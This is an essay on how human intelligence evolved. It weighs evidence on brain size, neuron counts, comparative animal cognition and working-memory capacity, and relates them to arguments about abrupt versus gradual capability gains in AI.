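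This rules out a single set of new abilities that appeared everywhere 50,000 years ago, but not an earlier change in the mind whose effects took a very long time to show. Some of the African inventions were local and temporary. For example, people in southern Africa made finely worked Still Bay points only from about 77,000 to 70,000 years ago. Because such skills could disappear for thousands of years, they were probably not a direct product of new genes.

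### Why behaviour changed so late

In a blog post reviewing whether human intelligence had a single point of origin, Sarah Constantin concluded that prehistory seems to "weakly point against" one. A reader replied that moving modern behaviour back by 100,000 years doesn't solve the main puzzle. Brains grew for millions of years and levelled off about 150,000 years ago, but behaviour began to change faster only after that. The reader asked why modern behaviour hadn't accumulated all along if big brains lead to it.

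The number of steps in toolmaking began to climb about 450,000 years before the reader's date for the end of brain growth, so some of the advance in tools came while brains were still growing. A large brain also uses a lot of energy, and its benefits have to make up for that in every generation. Those brains must therefore have been useful for something that left few traces in stone, perhaps hunting, learning from others or managing rivals.

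Another of Constantin's readers said that farming, philosophy and industry arose at long intervals with no significant genetic change that he knew of. A third reader doubted this, since people have kept evolving. But if the second reader is even roughly right, a delay of tens of thousands of years between a capable brain and a new way of life needs no special explanation. The objection most damages the simple idea that power follows brain size.

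Tattersall and colleagues do propose a jump. They think people whose brains were already capable of language invented it spontaneously, and that this started a new, symbolic way of thinking. As support, they cite the recent shrinking of the brain within *Homo sapiens*. They take this to mean that modern thinking departed from the long trend toward bigger brains. But the shrinking could have other causes, and we can't tell from skull volumes when people first spoke.

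### What the record can resolve

A 100,000-year bin contains about 4,000 generations. Gingerich estimates that brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, in either direction, and by about 13 standard deviations over the whole 3.2 million years. If every change had been an increase, the human brain would have reached its full growth in fewer than 90 generations, or about 2,200 years. No population could keep that up, and the estimate probably includes some measurement error, but it shows how much faster than the long-run average a burst could be without leaving any sign in the data. According to Ben-Dor and Barkai, most fossil deposits can't reveal an episode of change shorter than about 10,000 years.

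The oldest known example of anything is also likely to date from after its actual origin. The oldest known stone tools are 3.3 million years old, but Key statistically estimates, from how the known early sites are spread over time, that flaked tools originated about 3.9 million years ago. A sudden beginning in the record may therefore only mark when something became common enough to find.

Speech leaves no physical trace, and wood and hide rarely survive. A bead shows that somebody made a hole in a shell, but to conclude that its maker could use grammar, an archaeologist needs a theory connecting the two. If that theory is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong however accurately the bead is dated. Currie and Killin describe using background theory to infer minds from material remains as the basis of cognitive archaeology.

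More complex tools need not mean cleverer people, either. In a model that Henrich published in 2004, everyone in a group of *N* people tries to copy its most skilled member. A typical copy falls short by an amount *α*, but copies vary by an amount *β*, and now and then somebody surpasses the original. The average skill then changes in each generation by

*β*(ln *N* + 0.58) − *α*

If *α* is seven times *β*, skill declines in any group smaller than about 600 and improves in any larger one. Four separate groups of 300 would each slowly lose the craft, but if they began to learn from one another, their skill would start to improve without any change in their brains. This threshold is like the one for retaining knowledge, except that here the number of people determines which side a group is on.

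Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas applied a related model to the archaeological record in 2009. They estimated that Africa was about as densely populated around 100,000 years ago as Europe was when its supposed revolution began, which might explain why similar behaviour appeared at such different times. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence doesn't support a general link between population size and cultural complexity. Nobody has a reliable count of how many people were in contact with one another at the time, so we can't tell from a burst of new tools whether their makers had become cleverer or had only met more people to learn from.

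## What comparisons across species show about brain size and ability

Unlike extinct hominins, living animals can take tests, and anatomists can count the cells in their brains. If ability rises smoothly with brain size among other animals, and humans do about as well as that trend predicts, the extra size might be enough to explain the human lead. If humans do far better than the trend predicts, something besides size must have changed.

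### Neurons and brain weight

A cow and a chimpanzee both have brains of about 400 grams, but a chimpanzee's behaviour is far more complex. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel attributes differences like this to the number of neurons in the brain. To make cells much easier to count, her laboratory breaks brain tissue down into a suspension of loose nuclei. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) reviews counts from more than thirty species and finds that large brains are built differently in different groups of mammals.

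Rodents with more neurons have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times heavier. In primates, neuron size hardly increases with the number of neurons, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is only 10 or 11 times heavier. A rodent with a brain as heavy as a human's would have about 12 billion neurons. Humans have about 86 billion, the number Herculano-Houzel expects for any primate with a brain that size. She estimates 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

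She concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and Cannell describes it the same way. The human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is also not unusually rich in neurons for a primate. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, some other primates have more cortical neurons relative to the rest of the brain.

The two scaling rules show how an improvement in design can matter little at first and a lot later. Suppose a small rodent and a small primate start with the same number of neurons. In the primate line, the number of neurons grows in proportion to brain weight, while in the rodent line it grows as the 2/3 power of brain weight. The primate has about twice as many neurons as the rodent when both brains are ten times heavier, and ten times as many when both are a thousand times heavier. This is like Ngo's example of a training method whose benefit grows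 with computing power. But the advantage grows smoothly, so it would not cause a jump unless brain size jumped too.

The figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain because it comes from the brains of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that the true average could be from 73 to 99 billion. Another team used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. The lightest of those five brains had about 72 billion neurons, and the heaviest had 63 billion. Since the chimpanzee figure is also an estimate, we can safely say only that humans have two to four times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

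Herculano-Houzel's line relates the number of neurons in a brain to the brain's weight. It doesn't measure ability, so humans could fall exactly on the line and still think far better, or no better, than their neuron count would predict.

### Elephants, whales and birds

In the same chapter, Herculano-Houzel predicted that humans have more neurons than any other animal and suggested that this might explain human abilities. A year later, *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported that the brain of one African elephant had three times as many neurons as a human brain.

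| | Brain weight | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

Almost all of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Most mammals have about four neurons there for every one in the cortex, but the elephant had 45. The extra neurons may control the trunk or process the very low sounds elephants use to communicate. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex, not in the whole brain, explains human ability.

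The cortex is a reasonable place to look, because so much planning and reasoning depends on it. Humans also have more cortical neurons than elephants, whichever human count is right. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review of three studies, gives average human counts of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion. But the elephant was the reason for switching from the total count to the cortical count, so it can't also serve as an independent test of the cortical count.

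Herculano-Houzel expected whales to have few neurons for their size, perhaps 21 billion in a brain of 3.65 kg. But in 2014 Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale alone contains about 37 billion. If that is right, either the number of cortical neurons is a poor guide to ability across distantly related mammals, or pilot whales are far cleverer than anyone has shown.

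Birds have small brains but pack their neurons tightly. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported in 2016 that parrots and songbirds, which include crows and ravens, have on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. This might explain why ravens did well on the ape tests described earlier. The higher neuron density also makes brain volume a misleading measure for comparing birds with mammals.

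### Self-control in 36 species

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published the results of two tests of self-control on 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes both tests. In the first, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched it move somewhere else. The animal failed if it searched the old place. In the second, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent one. It failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall of the tube.

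Total brain volume predicted the scores best, while the size of a species' social groups was a poor predictor. The brain volume result is the most direct evidence that a mental skill improves with brain size across many species, but later work suggests the trend is much less general.

*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reports that monkeys and apes were the only group to beat chance on the first test. It adds that MacLean's team had found a reliable link with brain size in monkeys and apes but none in other mammals. The comparison included only three bird species, so it provides little evidence about birds.

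*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* later found that these birds controlled their movements as well as great apes did, despite having much smaller brains. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that larger-brained birds still did better than smaller-brained ones. There may be one trend for birds and another for primates, which would make sense if the number of neurons matters more than brain volume. However, *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* found that a small songbird also did well with the transparent tube, which neuron density doesn't obviously explain.

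The tube may not test self-control in every species. Parrots are among the best animals at giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* therefore examines whether parrots that fail the tube test lack self-control or whether the test measures it badly. A bird that has never seen clear plastic may not realise that the tube has a wall.

Neither test can show whether humans fit the trend. An animal that reaches round the tube every time gets a perfect score, so a human can't score higher.

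### One score for every primate

Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023), in *The ten-million-year explosion*, tried to score living and extinct primates on one scale. They used data from more than 4,000 publications on how often 68 living species used tools, extracted hidden food, invented new behaviour, learned from others or deceived them. They adjusted the counts for how much researchers had studied each species and combined them into a score for general ability, called G. They then worked out how G rises with brain volume and used this to calculate G for 68 extinct species and for humans.

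| Species | Brain volume | G | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow baboon | 163 ml | −0.76 | behaviour |
| Guinea baboon | 155 ml | 0.74 | behaviour |
| Chimpanzee | 368 ml | 1.24 | behaviour |
| Bornean orangutan | 377 ml | 0.71 | behaviour |
| Western gorilla | 490 ml | 0.02 | behaviour |
| *Paranthropus robustus* | 493 ml | 1.47 | brain volume |
| *Homo erectus* | 991 ml | 3.57 | brain volume |
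| Human | 1,349 ml | 5.08 | brain volume |
| Neanderthal | 1,404 ml | 5.31 | brain volume |

G is measured in standard deviations, with zero roughly the primate average. Among living species, those with a brain volume one standard deviation larger tended to score about 0.55 higher on G. Brain size relative to body size did not reliably predict the score, although people have often used it as a sign of intelligence. Capuchin monkeys, for example, have larger brains for their bodies than gorillas, but gorillas do better in laboratory tests.

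The researchers calculated the human score of 5.08 from the line, so it can't be used to test whether humans fall on the line. They also had to extend the line a long way, since no other living primate in the study has a brain volume above about 490 ml. Even within the other living primates' range of brain sizes, the predictions can be far off. *Paranthropus robustus*, an extinct relative of ours, had a brain about as big as a gorilla's, and its predicted score is 1.47, while the gorilla's score from recorded behaviour is 0.02. The two baboons have brains of nearly equal size, but their scores differ by 1.5 points.

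The chimpanzee score is the average of three estimates, 0.18, 1.26 and 2.27, which vary with the statistical method. The lowest places chimpanzees below every extinct hominin in the study, and the highest places them above *Homo habilis*. The gap between humans and chimpanzees ranges from 2.5 to 5.1 points, so the study can't provide the scale of ability missing from Yudkowsky's argument from brain size.

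It is also unclear how well G measures ability. G correlated at 0.95 with one set of learning tests but at only 0.48 with a broader set of laboratory results. A species that seldom needs tools to get its food may score low however clever it is. Counting human behaviour in the same way would not help either, because most human tool use comes from culture.

Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues conclude that G evolved in bursts, with the largest coming after our ancestors split from those of gorillas about ten million years ago. But they base the extinct species' scores entirely on brain volume, and one value per species can't show the increase in brain size within species that Püschel and colleagues found. Their result therefore adds little evidence that ability jumped.

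### Learning to pick the odd one out

Species can be compared more directly by how quickly they learn. Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that humans differ from other primates mainly in how much information their brains can handle. They therefore expect species to differ even in simple learning. In an odd-one-out task, an animal sees several objects and gets a reward for choosing the one that doesn't match the others.

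| | Trials to reach 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Children aged three to five | about 203 |

Chimpanzees learned about 1.6 times as fast as monkeys, and children learned 11 times as fast as chimpanzees. If the monkeys' brains were about 89 ml, like those of rhesus macaques, the chimpanzees' brains were about four times as large, and each doubling of brain volume cut the number of trials needed by about a fifth. On that trend, an animal with a human-sized brain should need about 1,450 trials, but the children needed a seventh of that.

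This suggests that humans are far off the line, but a line through two points is weak evidence, and the children had other advantages. They could talk, and many had probably played games that involve sorting or matching. A child who already has the idea of "different" only has to discover that it applies here, while a monkey may have to learn the idea itself. The children's speed could reflect a better brain, a few years of human culture, or both. Comparing children who know different numbers of relevant words, or apes with and without training in symbols, on the same task would help separate these explanations.

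### A difference of degree or of kind

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that human and animal minds differ in kind. In their view, other animals can learn from similarities they perceive, but only humans can reason about relations between relations. A person can see, for example, that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, even though the two pairs look different. Such a capacity would help with language, science, tools and understanding other people, so one change to the brain could have had very wide effects.

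Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that the boundary is not so sharp. Children under five often fail such problems, but they do better when they know a word such as "same" for the relation. Chimpanzees that have learned to use symbols can also solve some of them. Crows can match pairs of objects by whether the objects in each pair are the same or different, though apes learn this more readily.

Other skills supposedly unique to humans show a similar pattern. In one experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchins learned the first two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only the children, who were three and four years old, learned the third. Chimpanzees use about 20 kinds of tool, yet animals in the wild rarely use one tool to make another. Macaques can learn to group symbols in a hierarchy, but they need more training than people do.

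Cantlon and Piantadosi also point out that researchers in almost every field have proposed a different key ability, such as grammar, imitation or understanding other minds. These can't all be the one key ability, and explaining each with a separate mutation would be complicated. A general increase in capacity would improve them all at once.

However, an animal can partly succeed at a task without using the same ability as a human. A crow might solve a matching problem by noticing that one picture looks more varied than another, without any idea of "sameness". The symbols that helped the chimpanzees came from humans, so Penn and his colleagues could accept that apes can use such symbols and still ask why no wild ape invented them. To settle whether the ability is the same, researchers would need to test whether animals can solve new problems without further training when choosing by visible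 similarity gives the wrong answer.

The two views lead to different predictions about what happens when builders make a machine larger without changing its design. If the human difference is one of degree, the larger machine should get better at relational problems too. Smaller versions should solve the easiest ones, or harder ones with help, before larger versions solve them reliably. If the difference is one of kind, a machine without the right mechanism should improve at other things but keep failing at relational problems, whatever its size, until someone changes the design. It should then improve quickly in many fields at once.

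A sudden gain wouldn't by itself show which view is right, since extra capacity could also push a machine past a threshold. The best test would be to train one design at several sizes on the same data and look for partial success in the small versions. Even that would be hard to interpret if the machines were trained on human writing because, like the trained chimpanzees, they would start out with human symbols.

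### What limits a larger brain

Scaling up the primate brain has drawbacks. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, regardless of their size. At that rate, a human brain would need 516 kilocalories a day and a chimpanzee's about 170. The extra energy is a lot for an ape that already spends much of the day eating, and she suggests that our ancestors could get that much only because they learned to cook. Large-brained animals also tend to mature late and have few young, which makes it harder for a species to recover from a disaster.

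Energy limits computers too, but a company can buy more of it, and a large data centre can draw millions of times as much power as a brain. Copying a trained system also takes far less time than raising a child.

Wiring also makes it harder to enlarge a brain. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, making a nerve fibre twice as wide doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40 percent. If a brain became twice as wide, its signals would have to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time. Its fibres would then have to be about four times as wide, and would use about four times as much energy per millimetre over twice the length.

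Evolution has mostly avoided this problem by keeping connections local. In primates, the number of cortical neurons with long-range connections grows as the 0.84 power of the total number of cortical neurons. Humans have three times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, so the share with long-range connections should be about a sixth lower in humans. That may be a disadvantage, because people with the most direct links between brain areas tend to do better on tests of IQ and working memory.

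Computers face the same problem, since moving data between chips takes time and energy. But a signal crosses a kilometre of optical fibre in about five microseconds, far less time than a nerve impulse takes to cross a human head. A machine can therefore be much larger than a brain before distance delays its signals as much.

Neurons can't shrink indefinitely either. They produce signals using protein valves that sometimes open by accident. A wide nerve fibre has so many valves that one accidental opening doesn't matter, but in a fibre thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres, one can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest fibres already produce about six false signals a second, and would produce more than a hundred if they were slightly thinner.

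Very small transistors become unreliable too, but engineers can add error correction or switch to another kind of device, whereas natural selection can only modify existing parts. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist who studied these false signals, expects diminishing returns from larger brains rather than a fixed limit. His reasons are specific to neurons, so we can't infer from them where the returns to larger computers begin to fall.

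## Working memory: how a small increase in capacity could open new kinds of thought

Humans have perhaps two to four times as many neurons as chimpanzees, which seems a modest difference compared with the gap in what the two species can do. One explanation is that the extra neurons let a person hold a few more things in mind at once, and that some kinds of thought require a minimum number of things to be held together. Psychologists use the term *working memory* for the small store that holds whatever a mind is using at the moment, such as the first half of a sentence while a person reads or hears the second half.

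*On some statistical and cerebral aspects of the limits of working memory* (Manrique, Read and Walker, 2024) gives the example of an animal that can hold two items in working memory. The animal compares an unfamiliar creature with a predator it knows, and runs away if the two are alike. It can't also consider that the creature has no way of reaching it, because that would be a third item.

An animal might get around this limit by reasoning in stages. It could decide that the creature is dangerous, forget the comparison, and then combine "dangerous" with "can't reach me", which would need only two places in memory. So a small working memory rules out only thoughts that the animal can't divide into smaller steps. People get around their own limits in the same way, by grouping items (1, 9, 4 and 5 become 1945, the year World War II ended) and by writing things down.

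### Nuts, anvils and hammers

Read (2008), in *Working Memory*, argues that chimpanzees can hold only two or at most three concepts in mind at once, and therefore can't think recursively. A recursive procedure works on its own output. For example, "it is raining" can go inside "Mary thinks that it is raining", which can go inside "John says that Mary thinks that it is raining". To follow this, a mind has to remember the inner thought while it works out the outer one.

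His main evidence comes from wild chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea, which crack nuts by putting them on one stone, the anvil, and hitting them with another. A young chimpanzee can perform each action at about eighteen months and combine two of them at two and a half, but it doesn't manage the whole sequence until about three and a half, if at all. In sixteen years of records, 22 of the 29 animals aged three or over cracked nuts and 7 did not, although they could watch others do it. The ones that failed used only two of the three objects. One seven-year-old female, for example, put nuts on the anvil and hit them with her hand or foot.

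At Taï in Ivory Coast, where the anvils are tree roots and flat rocks, every chimpanzee learns to crack nuts. Read thinks that a fixed anvil is part of the surroundings and takes up no room in working memory, so a chimpanzee there needs to hold only two items in mind. He also considers other reasons for the failures at Bossou. Lack of a skilled mother can't fully explain them, because two females that never cracked nuts had young that learned from other adults. Scrounging doesn't seem to be more rewarding than cracking nuts either, since there is no report of a chimpanzee that learned to crack them and then gave it up.

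The weak point is the assumption that each object takes up a place in working memory. The stones and the nut are in plain view, and a chimpanzee can place the nut first and then think only about hitting it. Read acknowledges that other researchers describe the task as two pairings in a row, which would require room for only two items. If they are right, the animals that fail must lack something other than working memory capacity.

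Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, put the working memory capacity of chimpanzees at 2 ± 1 items, against a traditional figure of 7 ± 2 for humans. These are the ranges expected in practice, not margins of error. They pool two experiments in which 7 of 28 chimpanzees failed to learn nut cracking, a quarter of the animals, which is the same proportion that fails at Bossou. But in two smaller experiments in Read's earlier paper, 3 of 8 animals failed, and at a zoo all 13 did. Over all five experiments, 23 of 49 failed. Read and colleagues suggest that the zoo animals were too old to learn. But if age matters that much, a chimpanzee could fail to learn nut cracking without having a small working memory.

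Read finds the same limit when chimpanzees play with objects. The chimpanzees sometimes sort objects into two matching groups at once but hardly ever into three, while children start making three or more groups at about age three. Yet capuchin monkeys, which form only the simplest groups on their own, learned to sort objects into a hierarchy after four years of rewarded training. So an animal's spontaneous behaviour can fall well short of what it can learn.

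Kanzi, a bonobo that learned to communicate with symbols, produced 12,260 single symbols, 1,294 pairs and 129 longer combinations. Children of about the same age use two or more words more than half the time. Read sees this difference as a sign of a small working memory, but Kanzi's pairs were about a tenth as common as single symbols, and longer combinations were about a tenth as common as pairs. A hard limit of two or three items should produce a much sharper drop at the limit than before it. The steady decline could also mean that Kanzi seldom had a reason to add more symbols.

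Read also estimates capacity from how it grows with age. Children's scores on thirteen sets of tests rise in a straight line from infancy to puberty, by roughly one item every 20 months if an adult holds seven. Children can hold about two items at 42 months, the age at which young chimpanzees are learning to crack nuts. Read assumes that chimpanzees' capacity stops growing soon afterwards, because most of their brain growth is over by then. But children's capacity keeps growing long after their brain growth has slowed. If chimpanzees' capacity also kept growing at the children's rate until puberty, at about 80 months, it would reach nearly four. Read thinks chimpanzees probably gain capacity more slowly than children, which would lower the figure, but it is hard to say by how much.

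If our common ancestor with chimpanzees could hold only two or three items in working memory, capacity must have grown since, and Read looks for that growth in stone tools. He argues that toolmakers two million years ago controlled an edge, makers of handaxes controlled a surface, and the people who struck long blades within the last 50,000 years controlled a solid shape. Removing one blade leaves the stone ready for the next, so he counts the technique as recursive. However, he uses brain size to stand in for working memory, so his evidence is the same loose match between brains and tools already seen in the fossils.

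The human figure of seven also includes the help people get from tricks such as repeating a phone number under their breath. Manrique and colleagues estimate that humans hold about four items without such tricks and seven with them, while chimpanzees hold about two either way. On these estimates, humans can store only about twice as much as chimpanzees without tricks, and much of the human advantage comes from managing that storage well.

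### A general increase in capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi make a broader claim than Read, who counts items in working memory. They consider how much information per unit of time a brain can store and pass between its parts. They think humans gained a general, genetic increase in this capacity, which led to grammar, complex tools, mathematics and insight into other minds. The biological change could have been simple, such as a mutation that extended the period when a fetus produces cortical neurons. This period is longer in humans than in other primates, and extending it would have enlarged many parts of the system together.

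They argue that the increase had to be general, because improving one ability is of little use if the others can't draw on it. Someone who notices how a tool works also has to remember it and connect it with other knowledge.

If they are right, other animals should partly succeed at supposedly human tasks and do measurably worse at basic learning and memory. The crows and chimpanzees that solve some relational problems fit this prediction, and so do the apes that learn the odd-one-out task much more slowly. An experiment with a child and a bonobo also fits. Both began learning a symbol keyboard and spoken English at three months. Over nine months of testing from the age of two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 units of meaning to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15.

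The bonobo understood much more language than it produced. It could tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water, which requires attention to word order. But it had trouble with requests to hand over two foods at once. These requests are grammatically simple but require holding more in memory, so limited working memory explains the failure better than an inability to understand grammar does.

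Language also lets people do more with the same capacity. A person who knows the word "aunt" can think about an aunt without keeping in mind a parent, the parent's sister and the link between them. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a cycle in which greater capacity makes words easier to learn, and knowing those words frees capacity for other thoughts. They suggest that increasingly demanding cultures favored people with greater capacity. Their theory is therefore compatible with Henrich's, and adds an account of what changed in the mind.

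### Why a short memory hides patterns

Their model of learning shows why a little more room might matter so much. A learner sees a string of letters and looks for a rule that would produce it, using simple operations such as joining two things or repeating something. For *abbabbabb*, the learner could join *b* to *b*, join *a* to the result, and repeat the whole thing three times:

repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 3)

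If each operation, letter and number counts as one piece, the rule has seven pieces and the string has nine letters. The rule is shorter than the data, so the learner has found a pattern and can continue the string indefinitely by increasing the 3. For *abbabb*, the rule still has seven pieces but the string has only six letters, so memorising the string takes fewer pieces than storing the rule.

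Cantlon and Piantadosi compared every possible string with the shortest program that would produce it. Very short strings generally had no program shorter than themselves. A learner could detect patterns only if it could hold more than about four or five items in memory. With less capacity, even an ideal learner could do little but memorise.

Most long strings have no pattern either. Fewer than one in 500 strings of 0s and 1s of any given length can be shortened by ten digits or more, because there are too few short descriptions for the rest. But the world contains far more regularity than chance would produce, and a longer memory can help a learner notice it.

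The threshold depends on which operations are available and how length is measured. By the crude count above, the shortest string worth compressing is *aaaa* (repeat, a, 4). A string of two alternating letters must be six letters long to be worth compressing, as in *ababab*, and one that repeats *abb* must be nine. The model is therefore better evidence that thresholds exist than that the important one is at four or five.

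A creature with a smaller memory can also predict the letters without knowing the rule. In *abbabbabb*, the letters *ab* always lead to *b*, *bb* to *a*, and *ba* to *b*. An animal that remembered only the last two letters could learn these three habits over many trials and then predict every letter. But if the string changed to *cddcddcdd*, it would have to start again, while a learner with the rule would only have to swap the letters. Primates show a similar difference when researchers keep switching which of two objects hides food. Apes tend to learn a general strategy for switches, while lemurs and their close relatives learn each one afresh.

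Habits like these fail with some patterns. Suppose a string is valid if it has any number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. A machine that checks this has to count. With three bits of memory, it has only eight states, so it can't distinguish nine different counts. Computer scientists have proved that a machine can recognise only the simplest class of patterns if its memory grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of its input's length. Cantlon and Piantadosi compare this result to the gap between animal communication and human grammar.

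The comparison is loose, because the proof concerns memory that can grow without limit, and every brain's memory is limited. Even people get lost when two clauses are nested inside a sentence, as in "The dog the cat the boy owned chased barked." So the proof shows that more memory can make it possible to handle a new class of patterns, but it gives no reason to put the dividing line between chimpanzees and humans.

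### A is to B as C is to D

Working memory limits everyday reasoning by analogy. Comparing doghouses with birdhouses involves four items (dog, doghouse, bird and birdhouse), and someone who can hold only three in mind will have one incomplete pair. Cantlon and Piantadosi think children's reasoning leaps forward when they can first relate four items, and that other primates rarely get that far.

Tests of children give this some support. Between the ages of three and five, children come to understand that other people can have false beliefs. Their general ability to handle relations accounted for 80 percent of the age-related differences in their scores on tests of this understanding. But many things improve together at that age, so the figure doesn't show that the ability to handle relations produces the understanding of false beliefs.

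The age at which children develop these abilities is also unclear. Cantlon and Piantadosi give the age for handling four-item relations as 11 in one passage and three to five in another. Manrique and colleagues describe an experiment in which children matched sets of pictures by whether the pictures in each set were the same or different. Only the six-year-olds reliably used the ideas of "same" and "different". Younger children who succeeded mostly went by how varied the pictures looked.

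Words probably explain part of the spread. A child who knows the word "same" can replace each pair of objects with a label and then compare two labels instead of four objects. This is plausibly also why chimpanzees that have learned symbols do better at such problems. The number of items a thinker must hold in mind to solve a problem therefore depends on what the thinker already knows.

### A gradual cause with an abrupt effect

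Suppose a mind's capacity varies from moment to moment around an average, with a standard deviation of half an item. The table shows how often such a mind could hold the four items an analogy needs.

| Average capacity | Chance of having room for four items |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 3.5 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 4.5 | 84% |
| 5 | 98% |

These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a steady increase in capacity can have almost no effect for a long time and then a large one. Raising capacity from two items to three hardly affects four-item thought, but raising it from three to five makes such thought routine instead of rare. If grammar, analogy and insight into other minds all depend on four-item relations, they should all improve over the same narrow range of capacity.

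Yudkowsky could use this as an example of a modest change to the brain with enormous effects. Christiano could reply that a mind with an average capacity of 3.5 already succeeds about one time in six, so anyone who tested it would see the ability coming. The theory relates ability to capacity, not time, so it doesn't show how long the steep part of the curve lasts. If capacity grew in step with brain volume, which took about three million years to triple, even the steep part probably lasted hundreds of thousands of years.

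### The chimpanzee who beat the students

In 2007 a young chimpanzee called Ayumu seemed to contradict this. Numerals appeared scattered across a touchscreen for as little as 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The player then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. With five numerals at the shortest exposure, Ayumu got about 80 percent of trials right and easily beat a group of university students.

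The comparison was unfair because the chimpanzees had practised and the students had not. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, the chimpanzees did fifty trials four times a week for a year, or about 10,000 trials. Two other students who trained on the task got 90 percent right. People who played an online version also did better than the original students, though not as well as the chimpanzees.

The game also requires less memory than it seems. In an earlier version, the numerals stayed visible until the player touched the first one. With five numerals, the player then has to remember only three positions, because the fifth numeral must be in the last square left. Someone who remembers two and guesses the third will be right half the time. Ayumu's mother, Ai, was right 65 percent of the time. Read and colleagues conclude that she could hold two items, because 13 successes in 20 trials are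 not clearly better than half. But twenty trials are too few to rule out a larger capacity. After more training Ai reached 80 percent, which by the same reasoning means she remembered a third position on about 60 percent of trials.

Ayumu's results are harder to reconcile with a limit of two. Read and colleagues report that he could also manage eight briefly flashed numerals with 80 percent accuracy, which means he must usually have remembered more than six positions. They attribute this to a camera-like image and don't count it as working memory. They may be right, but the human figure of seven includes the benefit of rehearsal and other tricks, so excluding only the chimpanzee's special methods will exaggerate the difference.

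### Cards, boxes and taps

A mental snapshot is less useful in other tests. In a computer version of the game in which players turn over cards to find matching pairs, chimpanzees did slightly better than chance with two or three pairs and no better than chance with four. People's advantage over chance grew as the number of pairs increased. In a test that involved tapping a sequence of locations from memory, baboons consistently beat chance with three or four locations and humans with up to six.

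Chimpanzees came closer to children in an experiment with boxes of food. They could open up to six boxes, one at a time, and had to avoid the ones they had already emptied. In the hardest version, the experimenters shuffled the boxes after each choice, so only their appearance showed which was which. One chimpanzee, Kofi, opened an average of 5.7 boxes before making a mistake, compared with 4.0 for seven-year-old children.

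Read and colleagues object that this compares the best chimpanzee with the average child. They leave Kofi out, make a generous adjustment for animals that had faced fewer than six boxes, and get an average of 3.4 for the other eight. To interpret these scores with a simple model, suppose a player avoids the boxes it opened most recently and otherwise chooses at random.

| Recent boxes remembered | Average number opened before a mistake |
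|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 6.0 |

On this model, a typical chimpanzee remembered about one box, the seven-year-olds nearly two, and Kofi more than four, though he had only six trials. Read's growth line gives seven-year-olds a capacity of about four items, so the game apparently doesn't use a child's full capacity, and it may not use a chimpanzee's either. The results still suggest that some chimpanzees can exceed a limit of 2 ± 1.

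How far human memory exceeds that of monkeys depends heavily on the measure. People's span on the tapping test is one and a half to two times that of baboons. Human memory for items in a list fades about three times more slowly than monkeys' does, and by one estimate people can store 50 times as many pictures as baboons. Cantlon and Piantadosi write that evolution doubled human information capacity, which roughly fits the results for span but not the estimate for pictures. The differences suggest that several kinds of capacity grew by different amounts, which a theory of one global increase would have to explain.

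### More room or a new kind of symbol

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues think humans gained an inner symbolic language, not just more working memory. They think other primates lack this language, which lets people build complex ideas by combining and repeating simple ones.

The letter-string model can't be used to choose between the two explanations, because its learner already has the operations *pair* and *repeat*. To find any rule in *abbabbabb*, the learner needs both these operations and enough room to hold the letters. The model therefore shows that capacity is necessary, but not that capacity is what changed in human evolution.

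People are clearly better at geometry than other primates, as Dehaene's view predicts. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that it is unclear whether other primates lack the mental operations or only the memory to use them. In the experiment where macaques needed extra training to group symbols in a hierarchy, children with larger working memories were more likely than other children to group them that way. This is consistent with a difference in memory capacity between the species, although training might have taught the macaques a substitute for the human method.

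Greater capacity should help with all material, including material with no pattern, while better symbols should help most where there is a rule to find. The human lead in remembering thousands of unrelated pictures therefore favors the capacity explanation. On the tapping test, however, people seemed to use the distances between locations as well as the locations themselves, which looks more like a search for structure. A stronger test would compare how much baboons and people gain from regularity, using regular and irregular sequences short enough for the baboons to manage.

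### Working memory in machines

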